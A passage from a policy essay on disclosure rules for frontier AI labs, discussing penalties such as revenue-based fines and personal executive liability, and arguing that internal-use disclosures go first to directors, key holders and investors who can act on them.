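Critics of disclosure are right that an abuse can continue after it becomes public. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Neither could make a lab stop using a model.

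Kwon and Casper list penalties that would strengthen disclosure rules. A regulator could fine a lab in proportion to its revenue, or stop it from releasing products until its internal use complied with the rules. Executives who knowingly misrepresented their internal systems could be held personally liable. Personal liability would do the most to prevent insider capture, because it would punish the executive who lied, whereas shareholders pay for a fine on the company.

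People also need information before they will create new powers. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that disclosure gives policymakers the evidence to decide whether more regulation is necessary. The argument is true, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather publish documents than accept limits. For example, Congress set up its committee on atomic energy within a year of learning about the bomb.

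Some people can already act on what they learn about a lab, if they learn it in time. A board can dismiss a chief executive, an engineer can refuse to help him, and outside key holders, if a lab had them, could decline to unlock the weights. Investors can sell their shares, and Anthropic's fell below their flotation price on the morning of the Axios report, though one morning's trading doesn't show why. A lab's disclosure rules should therefore send each item first to the people who can act on it. The independent directors should see a list of the chief executive's requests long before the public sees any totals, and the key holders should hear about a failed safety test before they next vote on using the model.
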